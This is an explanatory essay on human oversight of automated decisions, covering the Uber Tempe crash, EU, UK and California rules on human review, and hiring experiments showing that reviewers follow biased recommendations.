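Green argues first that people can't reliably do what these policies require. He also argues that the policies make flawed systems look safe, so agencies can adopt the systems without justifying them. For example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve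 sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that may never change a sentence.

Oversight rules also shift blame to lower-level staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they hadn't chosen the system.

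Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that people can oversee it effectively. The evidence would come from experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the system. The agency would then publish the justification and seek approval through a public review. Agency leaders would be responsible for the choice of system, and caseworkers only for how they used it.

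Human review can be worthwhile despite the first criticism. Green cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and even a poor reviewer can sometimes be worth having. But the criticism does mean that an organisation should test its reviewers before relying on them. The second criticism would hold even if reviewers were perfect. As Green points out, good quality control makes an unjust system harder to oppose, because its defenders can say that somebody checks every case.

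### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel. Her job was to monitor the car, which didn't wait for her approval before acting, but the case is still a good test of both views because investigators documented in detail what she and Uber each did.

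The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second before braking, in case of a false alarm and to let the driver take over. Uber had also programmed the car not to brake hard if braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it.

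Vasquez was looking down. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including 26.5 straight seconds on the same stretch of road earlier that evening. The NTSB found that she was streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time.

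The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointed at its drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, according to Volvo's simulations. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB considers long periods of distraction a typical result of monitoring a system that rarely fails.

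The criminal courts dealt only with Vasquez. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor who had reviewed the evidence announced that there was no basis for charging Uber but gave no reasons, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) notes. The case then went back to Phoenix-area prosecutors, who would decide whether to file charges, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for sending her out alone. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job", to keep her eyes on the road.

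The NTSB's findings against Uber had no direct legal effect. The agency doesn't assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

Vasquez could probably have prevented the death by doing her job, so she doesn't fit Elish's definition perfectly, and holding her answerable was reasonable. But Uber controlled much more of the risk, as its later changes show. When testing resumed, each car had two operators, Volvo's emergency braking was switched on, and a camera alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Vasquez couldn't have made any of those changes. She knew what her job was, but having a named person at the wheel still didn't prevent the crash.

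### When it is fair to blame the reviewer

A reviewer deserves blame for approving a harmful action only if a reasonable person in the same position would have refused it.

An approver needs the authority to refuse without a penalty. A caseworker who may refuse a proposal but loses a bonus for missing the daily target doesn't really have that authority. Paperwork can also weaken it. Green mentions agencies that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval whenever staff override an algorithm. Such rules may prevent careless overrides, but they also make it easier to agree with the software than to override it. If refusals at a gate need written reasons, approvals should need them too.

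The reviewer also needs enough time. A caseworker who approves 40 benefit decisions an hour has 90 seconds for each. If reading a file properly takes 10 minutes, whoever set that pace has ruled out a proper review. A reviewer who reports the problem and is told to carry on has a good defence.

To be responsible for a decision, a reviewer also needs enough evidence to judge it and the competence to understand that evidence. The reviewer who approved sending report.csv to the auditor couldn't see that it contained the wrong data, so the fault lay with the design of the request. Citibank's approvers could see the settings but misunderstood their effect, which is largely a failure of training and software design.

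In principle, Vasquez met all four conditions. She could brake at any time, she would have had a few seconds to do it, the road was visible, and the NTSB ruled out her experience and knowledge of the system as factors. Yet her distraction was also a predictable result of the job, so the conditions have to hold for a whole shift, not just for one decision.

When one of the conditions is missing, responsibility moves towards the person who could have provided it, such as the manager who set the pace or the designer who left out the account history. The reviewer may still be partly responsible, because one person's fault doesn't necessarily excuse another's. A clerk who approves transfers without opening them is at fault even if the manager's target was absurd. An organisation should therefore name the person who decided to rely on the gate, as well as the person who approved each action.

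### What the record should contain

Nobody can judge afterwards whether those conditions were met from a log that contains only a name and the word "approved". A useful record of the payment to a new account might look like this:

| Item | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The clerk's name, role and latest training | Authority and competence |
| What the screen showed | A saved copy of the request, with its warnings and linked evidence | Whether the clerk could have seen the problem |
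| The exact action approved | €8,400 to the account ending 4417, with a fingerprint of the request | Whether the system did what the clerk approved |
| Reasons | "Called the supplier on the number in our file. New account confirmed." | What the clerk checked |
| Time taken | Opened at 14:02, decided at 14:15, with 31 requests waiting | Whether the clerk had time to check |

The saved copy matters because the supplier's file may change. An investigator who opens the supplier's file six months later may find a warning that wasn't there when the clerk looked. The company should also record which version of the software prepared the request and who chose the settings. Otherwise, investigators will be able to trace only the reviewer's actions.

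If a clerk takes thirteen minutes to approve a decision, that proves little, because the time might include a phone call or a coffee break. A four-second approval is more informative, because nobody can phone a supplier that quickly. The clerk's reasons for approving are useful if they include a fact that someone else can check, such as the phone number they called.

Uber's data and video showed, to within a fraction of a second, what Vasquez was doing. If supervisors had watched more of the recordings before the crash, they might have noticed that drivers were using their phones. An organisation that opens its approval records only after something goes wrong will mostly use them to find someone to blame. Checking a sample each month could show that one team has twenty seconds to review each request, or that nobody opens the linked evidence. Reviewers should know who can see these records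 and for what purpose.

### European and British law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Software that only pays suppliers would probably not qualify. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the main aim of the oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

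Article 14 requires the system's design to let the people overseeing it understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. But awareness is a weak protection. Explaining automation bias to the students in Skitka's experiment only partly reduced it.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This directly covers two of the four conditions for fair blame. The Act doesn't set a minimum time for each decision. The organisation must also keep the system's logs for at least six months if it controls them, but the logs needn't contain the reviewer's reasons. Corrêa and colleagues criticise the Act for having no rules on how organisations should arrange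 oversight or how long it should last.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Green objects that people have to ask for help themselves after the harm has happened, and that the word "solely" encourages organisations to add a reviewer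 who approves everything.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A woman whose loan application had failed asked how it had calculated hers. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that it merely supplied a score, while the lender made the decision. The court rejected this argument because it would leave applicants without an explanation, since the lender wouldn't know how the score worked and the agency wouldn't have to explain it.

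So a lender's employee can sign every refusal without being the one who decides. The court set no threshold for drawing strongly on a score, and there is no obvious way to set one. Green mentions official guidance that treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the software too often. But a high rate of agreement, like a high approval rate, doesn't prove that the reviewer isn't checking. Requiring more disagreement could produce more mistakes, since studies have found that people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases.

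The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". To judge this, an organisation has to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is using software to evaluate or predict things about a person. The Act allows more solely automated decisions than before, but keeps stricter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, contest the decisions and obtain human intervention. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, so the organisation has to argue that its reviewer did more than click a button to approve the decision.

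### California's law on discipline and dismissal

California specifies the reviewer's duties in more detail. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It would be the first law of its kind in the United States, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026). It covers public and private employers of any size, as CDF Labor Law (2026) noted shortly before the signing.

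An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. According to an article in the National Law Review, this reviewer can use the data behind the output or other information, such as personnel files, work samples or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for the decision.

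The choice of evidence may be a weakness. Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker for scanning too few parcels, but the worker's scanner was broken. A manager who checks the recommendation against the scanning data will find that the data supports it. Speaking to the worker would reveal the mistake. An earlier version of the bill, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, required the reviewer to investigate independently and gather supporting information. The final version lets an employer do less, although a careful reviewer could still reject the scanning data as misleading.

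The employee must receive a separate written notice that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the result. The notice must also name a contact who can answer questions. On request, the employer must describe the employee's data that the system used.

Once someone shows that an employer used such a system to discipline or dismiss a worker, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system's output or that it followed the rules. This gives employers a strong reason to keep good approval records. The law doesn't define "primarily", so courts will probably have to. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, but public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages. A union agreement can waive the requirements if it does so explicitly and includes certain protections.

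SB 947 doesn't cover hiring. A broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered hiring, promotions, evaluations and independent contractors, according to another article in the National Law Review.

### Other American rules

Regulations from California's privacy agency apply from January 2027 to businesses that the state's consumer privacy law covers. They regulate technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in significant decisions about work (including hiring), housing, credit, education and healthcare. Technology falls outside these rules if a person knows how to interpret its output, reviews that output together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

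Green found that earlier policies lacked this kind of definition. The definition covers competence, evidence and authority, though it doesn't mention time. But it also exempts businesses that can demonstrate human involvement from duties such as telling people about the technology in advance and, in many cases, letting them opt out. Businesses therefore have a reason to overstate how involved their reviewers are.

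In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law on the use of AI in important decisions. As passed, it would have let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. In 2025, the legislature postponed the law's effective date from February to June 2026 and continued to discuss replacing it. The National Law Review still lists Colorado among the states that restrict automated tools in hiring and dismissal, but the 2024 wording may not be the law in force, so employers need to check before relying on it.

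| Law | Decisions covered | What the person must do | Does anyone have to show that the review catches errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk uses, including recruitment, credit and public benefits | Understand the system, watch for automation bias, and override or stop it when necessary | Oversight must be effective by design, but no catch rate is required |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Intervene if the affected person asks | No |
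| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Be meaningfully involved, or intervene on request | No |
| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal | Corroborate the output if the employer relies primarily on it | No, but the employer may have to prove that the review took place |
| California privacy regulations | Significant decisions, including hiring | Interpret and analyse the output, with authority to change the decision | No |
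| Colorado's 2024 act, as passed | Important decisions, including hiring | Review an appeal where technically feasible | No |

An organisation could satisfy most of these laws with a reviewer who misses nearly every error. The AI Act comes closest to requiring that oversight work, but a provider can still cite the system's design instead of measuring how many errors its users catch. Green's proposal would require evidence that oversight works before anyone uses the system.

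### The vendor's share

Most organisations buy the software that makes the recommendations, and the vendor has more influence over its errors than any reviewer does. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California, concerns whether a vendor can be liable under American discrimination law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's recruiting software, and all of them rejected him. He claims the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

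In July 2024, the judge let part of the case go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers handed over part of their traditional role to the software by letting it reject some candidates and recommend others. In May 2025, the judge granted preliminary certification of the age claim as a collective action, which allows other applicants aged 40 and over to join. The standard at that stage is lenient, and neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

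Even if Mobley wins, employers won't escape liability, because an agent's responsibility adds to that of the company it acts for. The courts in Mobley and SCHUFA applied different laws, but both looked at what the software did and not only at who had formally made the decision. A vendor's contract stating that the customer makes every final decision is less convincing if the software rejects applicants before anyone at the customer has seen them.

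## Approval gates in recruiting and hiring

In hiring, the harmful action is often a rejection. Employers that sort applications with software usually ask people to approve the applicants the software recommends, so a reviewer may never see a suitable applicant the software rejects. Experiments suggest that biased recommendations shift whom recruiters choose even when they read every application.

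### From advert to offer

Suppose a company wants to hire ten customer service agents and uses software at every step.

| Step | What the software may do | What people usually review | Who they don't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advert targeting | Choose who sees the job advert | The wording and the budget | People who never saw the advert |
| Screening | Reject applicants who fail a requirement | The list of requirements | Most rejected applicants |
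| Ranking | Score and sort the remaining applications | The top of the list | Applicants further down |
| Interview | Arrange interviews, sometimes score recorded answers | The applicants they meet | Applicants whom a low score kept out |
| Offer | Draft the offer | The chosen applicant and the salary | Nobody at this stage |

Reviewers pay the most attention at the end of hiring, when few applicants are left. A manager may spend an hour with each finalist and no time on the people who never saw the advert. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) cites research on how Facebook's choice of who sees an advert can lead to biased outcomes. A later approval gate can't correct that, because the people who weren't shown the advert never applied.

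The University of Washington cites a survey in which 80 percent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review. These answers were self-reported, and "human review" could mean reading each application or clicking once to confirm a list of 900 rejections.

### Rejections that nobody reads

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a company and 120 of them are suitable. Screening software puts forward 100 applicants, and a recruiter reads only their applications.

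| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Put forward, and read by the recruiter | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Rejected, and read by nobody | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

A perfect recruiter approves the 80 suitable applicants and refuses the other 20, so the company's records show the recruiter catching every mistake. But the software also wrongly rejected 40 people, a third of all the suitable applicants, and the recruiter caught none of those mistakes. A more careful recruiter or a second approver wouldn't catch them either.

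The company is also unlikely to find out later that it rejected a suitable applicant. It will probably notice if it interviews an unsuitable one, but it can't observe how someone it rejected would have done the job. Rejected applicants seldom know enough to complain. Software that learns from results can lack the same information. At Jobindex, a Danish job site that Kaya and Bogers studied, the recommendation software learned from the replies of candidates whom recruiters had contacted, so it had no replies from anyone else.

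Reading all 900 rejected applications would take 15 hours at one minute each, or 75 hours at five minutes each. An employer might still pay for that time if its reviewers reliably corrected the software's mistakes.

### Following a biased recommendation

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested what reviewers do when they see every applicant and the software favors one race. The 528 online participants chose candidates for 16 occupations, eight well paid, such as construction manager, and eight poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

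In each trial, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant's group. The researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, which helped to disguise the purpose of the study. The researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him, so in every remaining trial the participant had chosen two people from one racial group and one from the other.

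Each participant did the first trial without AI. The next three trials used simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The neutral AI recommended one candidate from each group, while the severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The researchers based the moderate bias on how often three real language models preferred white candidates, and also tested the same amount of bias in the opposite direction. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so the measurements may not describe the hiring software on sale in 2026.

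The table shows the estimated probability that a participant chose two white candidates and one other.

| AI recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Poorly paid jobs |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favoured other candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favoured white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severely favoured other candidates | 9% | 14% |

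The differences between no AI and neutral AI could be due to chance. Under moderate bias, participants favoured white candidates about as often as the AI did. Under severe bias, they were slightly less one-sided than the AI. Every comparison involving severe bias was statistically significant, but a few comparisons between moderate bias and the unbiased trials weren't.

The widely quoted figure of "about 90 percent" is the probability that a participant chose a majority from the group the AI favoured when the job was well paid and the AI was severely biased, not the share of chosen candidates who came from that group. Participants had to choose three people, so even those who accepted both of the AI's recommendations had to add a candidate it hadn't recommended. On average, participants selected about 95 percent of the favoured candidates and 55 percent of the others, compared with about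 75 percent of each without AI.

Following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie. The four candidates were equally good, time was short, and nothing in the CVs contradicted the recommendation. Participants also couldn't recognise the bias from one decision, because a fair system that picked two of the four at random would choose both white candidates one time in six. The harm appears only when many such decisions go the same way, and a recruiter who handles one vacancy at a time won't see that. People might resist more if the AI preferred a visibly weaker candidate, but this experiment didn't test that.

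Distrusting the AI did not reliably protect participants from its bias. Those who rated its recommendations as poor were still about 45 percent less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when it severely favoured non-white candidates. Neither hiring experience nor familiarity with AI in hiring helped explain who followed its recommendations.

### The 13 percent reduction

Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into pairs of categories, here race and social status. Many employers use similar tests in bias training. The University of Washington reports that bias fell by 13 percent among those who took the test first.

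That result is weaker than it sounds. People who took the test first chose Black or Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs about 13 percent more often. When choosing between white and Asian candidates, they chose Asian candidates for poorly paid jobs less often, by a similar amount. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect on how choices varied with the status of the job, but no single comparison between the two orders was significant.

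The reported change also concerns stereotypes about race and status, and is an average over all the trials, including those without AI. Wilson and colleagues don't report that the test made people less likely to follow a biased recommendation. The test takes five minutes, so an employer could easily try it, but shouldn't expect it to neutralise biased software.

### Professionals who followed the AI less

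The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues reported it in 2024 in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The applicants were real people whom the researchers had recruited earlier. In the hiring version, each had spent five minutes adding numbers. A professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, based on age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score. The professional's pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant had done correctly. The banking version worked similarly, but the applicants had decided how much of a loan to repay.

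A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had and that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. They also showed the AI's preferences and its grade for each characteristic.

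The professionals relied on both AIs equally, but not much. Even when the AI's overall grade for one applicant was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI.

Without AI, the professionals tended to choose women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. So a small amount of reliance on the generic AI was enough to reverse the gender bias, even though the professionals had received a warning.

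Before seeing any applicants, Italian professionals tended to say they preferred Italians, and German professionals tended to say they preferred Germans. These preferences also influenced their choices, about equally whether they used a fair AI, a generic AI or no AI. This eases the worry that prejudiced reviewers might use a fair AI's neutral scores to discriminate more precisely, but reviewers can still partly undo its neutrality.

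### Where the two experiments disagree

The American participants followed the AI closely, while the European professionals mostly relied on their own judgment. Gaudeul and colleagues describe their result as algorithm aversion and say they didn't find automation bias.

Differences between the candidates probably explain part of the gap. Wilson and colleagues made their candidates equally qualified, so participants had little besides the AI's recommendations to base a choice on. The European applicants differed in education, income and interview score, so a professional who thought interviews mattered most had a reason to disagree with the AI.

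The European professionals also knew what kind of AI they had, and their pay depended on their choices. The American participants received a fixed payment, and the researchers told them only that the study was about whether AI resembled human recommendations and saved time. Professional experience may also have mattered, though hiring experience didn't affect the American results. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which would make a recruiter more independent.

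Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, asked 694 professionals involved in screening to evaluate two invented CVs. The professionals trusted advice from a human expert more than advice from an algorithm, but they still favoured the unsuitable candidate when the algorithm's recommendation was inconsistent with the CVs.

The disagreement concerns how much people rely on AI. In both large experiments, biased software shifted decisions toward its bias, and human review did not remove the effect. The European result also shows why general scepticism isn't enough, since people who ignore good and bad advice equally will correct some of the software's mistakes but introduce others. Similarly, in the personnel-selection experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, a warning led participants to check more but not to choose better.

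### Less attention to better software

A reviewer has less reason to check software that is usually right. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this in 2022 by hiring 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 CVs each for a software engineering job. They had to pick out people with strong mathematical ability. The CVs came from an international survey of adult skills that had measured each person's ability, so Dell'Acqua could tell which decisions were right.

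Recruiters worked without AI or with one of three systems, and knew how accurate their system was. The first 12 CVs were for practice, with feedback. The results for the other 32, after adjustment for differences between recruiters, were:

| AI's accuracy | How often recruiters followed it | Time per CV | Correct decisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI | – | 20 s | 72% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 s | 75% |
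| About 85% | 74% | 19 s | 74% |
| More than 99% | 85% | 19 s | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each CV than those with the AI that was 85 percent accurate. They also made slightly more correct decisions, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The difference was borderline significant on a second measure that gave more credit for confident correct answers. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the weaker AI.

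Dell'Acqua explains the pattern with a mathematical model. Checking a CV costs the recruiter effort, *C*, which is less than half the value of a correct decision. After seeing the AI's advice, the recruiter estimates the probability *P* that the candidate is good, and makes the effort only if:

**C ≤ P ≤ 1 − C**

If *C* is 0.1, for example, the recruiter checks when *P* is 0.7 but accepts the AI's advice when it is 0.95. A more accurate AI produces more estimates close to 0 or 1, so the recruiter checks less often. In the model, a check always finds the right answer, so decisions are perfect with a useless AI because the recruiter checks everything. They are also perfect with a perfect AI, but worse in between.

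The value of an approval gate depends heavily on whether the reviewer's checking finds the right answer. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters working without AI were right only 72 percent of the time. Recruiters given an AI that was 85 percent accurate would have scored about 85 percent by always following it, but they overrode it about a quarter of the time, which lowered their score to 74 percent. Dell'Acqua suggests that employers may sometimes need less accurate AI to keep people attentive. The experiment is stronger evidence that people pay less attention when the AI is good than that employers should buy worse AI.

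The most accurate system reported the ability that the survey had measured instead of predicting it. The other two were prediction programs built for an earlier experiment, before employers commonly screened CVs with large language models. The recruiters' incentive to save effort has probably changed less than the software.

### Recruiters and software at Jobindex

Kaya and Bogers compared candidates chosen by recruiters, by AI and by both together in real recruiting at Jobindex. The recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people about vacancies. Since 2023, software has shown them 100 recommended candidates before they start searching. They can ignore the list, choose people from it, or look at it and then search for others. The search results hide names, photographs, ages and genders.

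The study covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. It measures fairness as the selection rate for available women divided by the rate for available men, so a ratio of 1 means that women and men had the same chance of being selected.

| Group of candidates | Ratio of women's to men's selection rate |
|---|---:|
| The software's top recommendations | 0.699 |
| Contacted when recruiters ignored the recommendations | 0.813 |
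| Contacted when recruiters looked at the recommendations | 0.854 |
| – from the recommended list | 0.791 |
| – from the recruiter's later searches | 0.876 |

The software alone produced the least balanced group of candidates, and the software and recruiters together produced the most balanced. Kaya and Bogers think the software may have learned recruiters' habits from the years when they still saw names and photographs. Recruiters partly corrected the imbalance when they chose from its list. They found the most balanced group in their own searches afterwards, where they could contact people the software hadn't recommended.

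This looks much more favorable to human review than the two experiments on biased AI. But the Jobindex recruiters had a different task. They assembled a list of about 23 people for each vacancy and had access to the whole database, while a reviewer who can only accept or reject recommended candidates cannot add candidates the system left out.

The study can't establish that combining software and people caused the better balance. Recruiters decided when to look at the recommendations, based partly on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. If they looked at them more often for jobs that attract women, that alone would raise the ratio. The difference between the combined process and recruiters working alone is also small, at 0.041. The paper's text gives it as 0.063, which is the gap between the later searches and recruiters working alone, so the reported statistical test may be for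 that comparison instead.

A ratio below 1 doesn't prove discrimination here either, because Kaya and Bogers compared selected candidates with everyone in the database, including people unqualified for the vacancy. If Jobindex advertised more jobs for electricians than for nurses, fair recruiters would contact more men. The study also measures who received a message, not who got a job.

### Managers who overruled a job test

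Recruiters often override software because they think they have noticed something it can't measure. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined whether such overrides lead to better hires, using data from 15 companies that adopted an online test for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The test, an earlier kind of automated hiring, was a questionnaire that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred.

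The companies introduced the test at different times in different places, which let Hoffman and colleagues compare hires made with and without it. Employees hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25 percent longer. Longer stays mattered because half of the employees who had left did so within 99 days, and the first weeks of the job were paid training.

An exception meant hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. On average, managers made 22 percent of the exceptions they could have made. Employees hired by the managers who made the most exceptions left sooner than those hired by other managers, and the companies that measured output per hour saw no gain in productivity to make up for it. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made the most should have hired at least as well as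 the others.

Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who overruled the test more often tended to hire people who stayed for less time, and they conclude that managers often overruled it because of bias or mistakes. The managers weren't randomly assigned to make more or fewer exceptions, so other differences between them may contribute to this pattern. The data also don't record job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would seem to have overruled the test. Nor does the study show that every override was bad.

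This is a reason for employers to ask for evidence with each override at a hiring gate. A colleague can check a claim like "She has done this job for two years", but not "a good feeling about him". The employer should also track how the overrides turn out, though it can observe only the people it hired and won't know how the rejected green applicants would have performed.

### How much independent review changes the outcome

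Human review may do little when reviewers usually follow the software. Suppose an AI selects 30 percent of group A and 15 percent of an equally qualified group B. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.15 ÷ 0.30, or 0.50. The four-fifths rule, a common American guideline, treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination, but it doesn't settle whether an employer has broken the law.

Suppose also that reviewers read every application, including the rejected ones. They follow the AI 90 percent of the time. In the other 10 percent of cases they judge independently and select 22.5 percent of each group. The selection rates become:

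**Group A: 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 22.5% = 29.25%**

**Group B: 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 22.5% = 15.75%**

The ratio rises from 0.50 to only 0.54, even though the reviewers are completely unbiased whenever they judge for themselves.

| Share of cases judged independently | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 30.0% | 15.0% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 29.3% | 15.8% | 0.54 |
| 25% | 28.1% | 16.9% | 0.60 |
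| 50% | 26.3% | 18.8% | 0.71 |
| 67% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 0.80 |
| 100% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 1.00 |

For the ratio to reach 0.80, reviewers would have to judge independently in two thirds of cases. In the Washington experiment, participants' choices for well-paid jobs under severe bias were consistent with following the AI about 81 percent of the time and otherwise choosing as they did without it. At that rate, the ratio in this example would be 0.57.

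If the reviewers saw only the applicants the AI had selected, they couldn't raise group B's selection rate. Refusing a third of the selected applicants from each group would leave 20 percent of A and 10 percent of B, and the ratio would still be 0.50. To reach 0.80, the reviewers would have to refuse more than a third of the selected applicants from A and none from B, which would treat individuals differently because of their group.

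Correcting the software is much more effective. If it selected 20 percent of group B and 25 percent of group A, the ratio of the two rates would be 0.80 even if the reviewers followed it every time. To correct it, the employer has to know that the selection rates differ, which individual reviewers can't tell from their own cases.

### A recommended arrangement

Employers can't afford to have people read every application carefully, but reviewers who read only the recommended ones will miss wrongful rejections. A better arrangement is to review a random sample of rejections, have reviewers judge applicants before seeing the software's score, monitor results by group, and give applicants a way to appeal. No experiment has tested all four measures together, and the evidence for them varies.

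**Sampled review of rejections.** The company with 900 rejections could review a random sample of 90. If 40 of the 900 were wrong, the sample would contain about four of them, with less than a 2 percent chance of containing none. At five minutes each, reviewing the sample would take seven and a half hours, compared with 75 hours for all 900.

Finding four mistakes helps only those four applicants, so the company would also have to look for a common cause. For example, if the software had rejected three of them for a gap in employment, the recruiter could read every other rejected application with such a gap. Four mistakes in a sample of 90 would be consistent with anything from about 15 to 100 wrongful rejections overall, so the company should combine samples from several vacancies to get a more precise estimate.

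The case for sampling is based on this arithmetic, not a trial. The Jobindex results offer some indirect support, since recruiters found a more balanced group when they looked beyond the software's list. Sampling won't reach people who never saw the advert. For them, the company has to compare the people who received the advert with those who could do the job.

Knowing that the software rejected an applicant could bias a recruiter who is checking that rejection. To avoid this, the company can mix the 90 sampled rejections with the 100 recommended applicants and hide the scores. The recruiter reads all 190 applications in random order and records a decision and a reason for each before seeing the software's decisions. The recruiter can then reconsider any decision that differs from the software's, and the company should keep both the recruiter's first and final decisions.

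The evidence for having people judge candidates before they see recommendations is mixed. In the Washington experiment, people chose both racial groups about equally before they saw any recommendations, but everyone did that trial first, and the researchers didn't test whether an early judgement reduced the influence of a later recommendation. Tests of judging first in other tasks, such as choosing ingredients, have also had mixed results. At Jobindex, recruiters who saw the recommendations first later made more balanced searches than those who skipped them, although the recruiters weren't randomly assigned to these groups.

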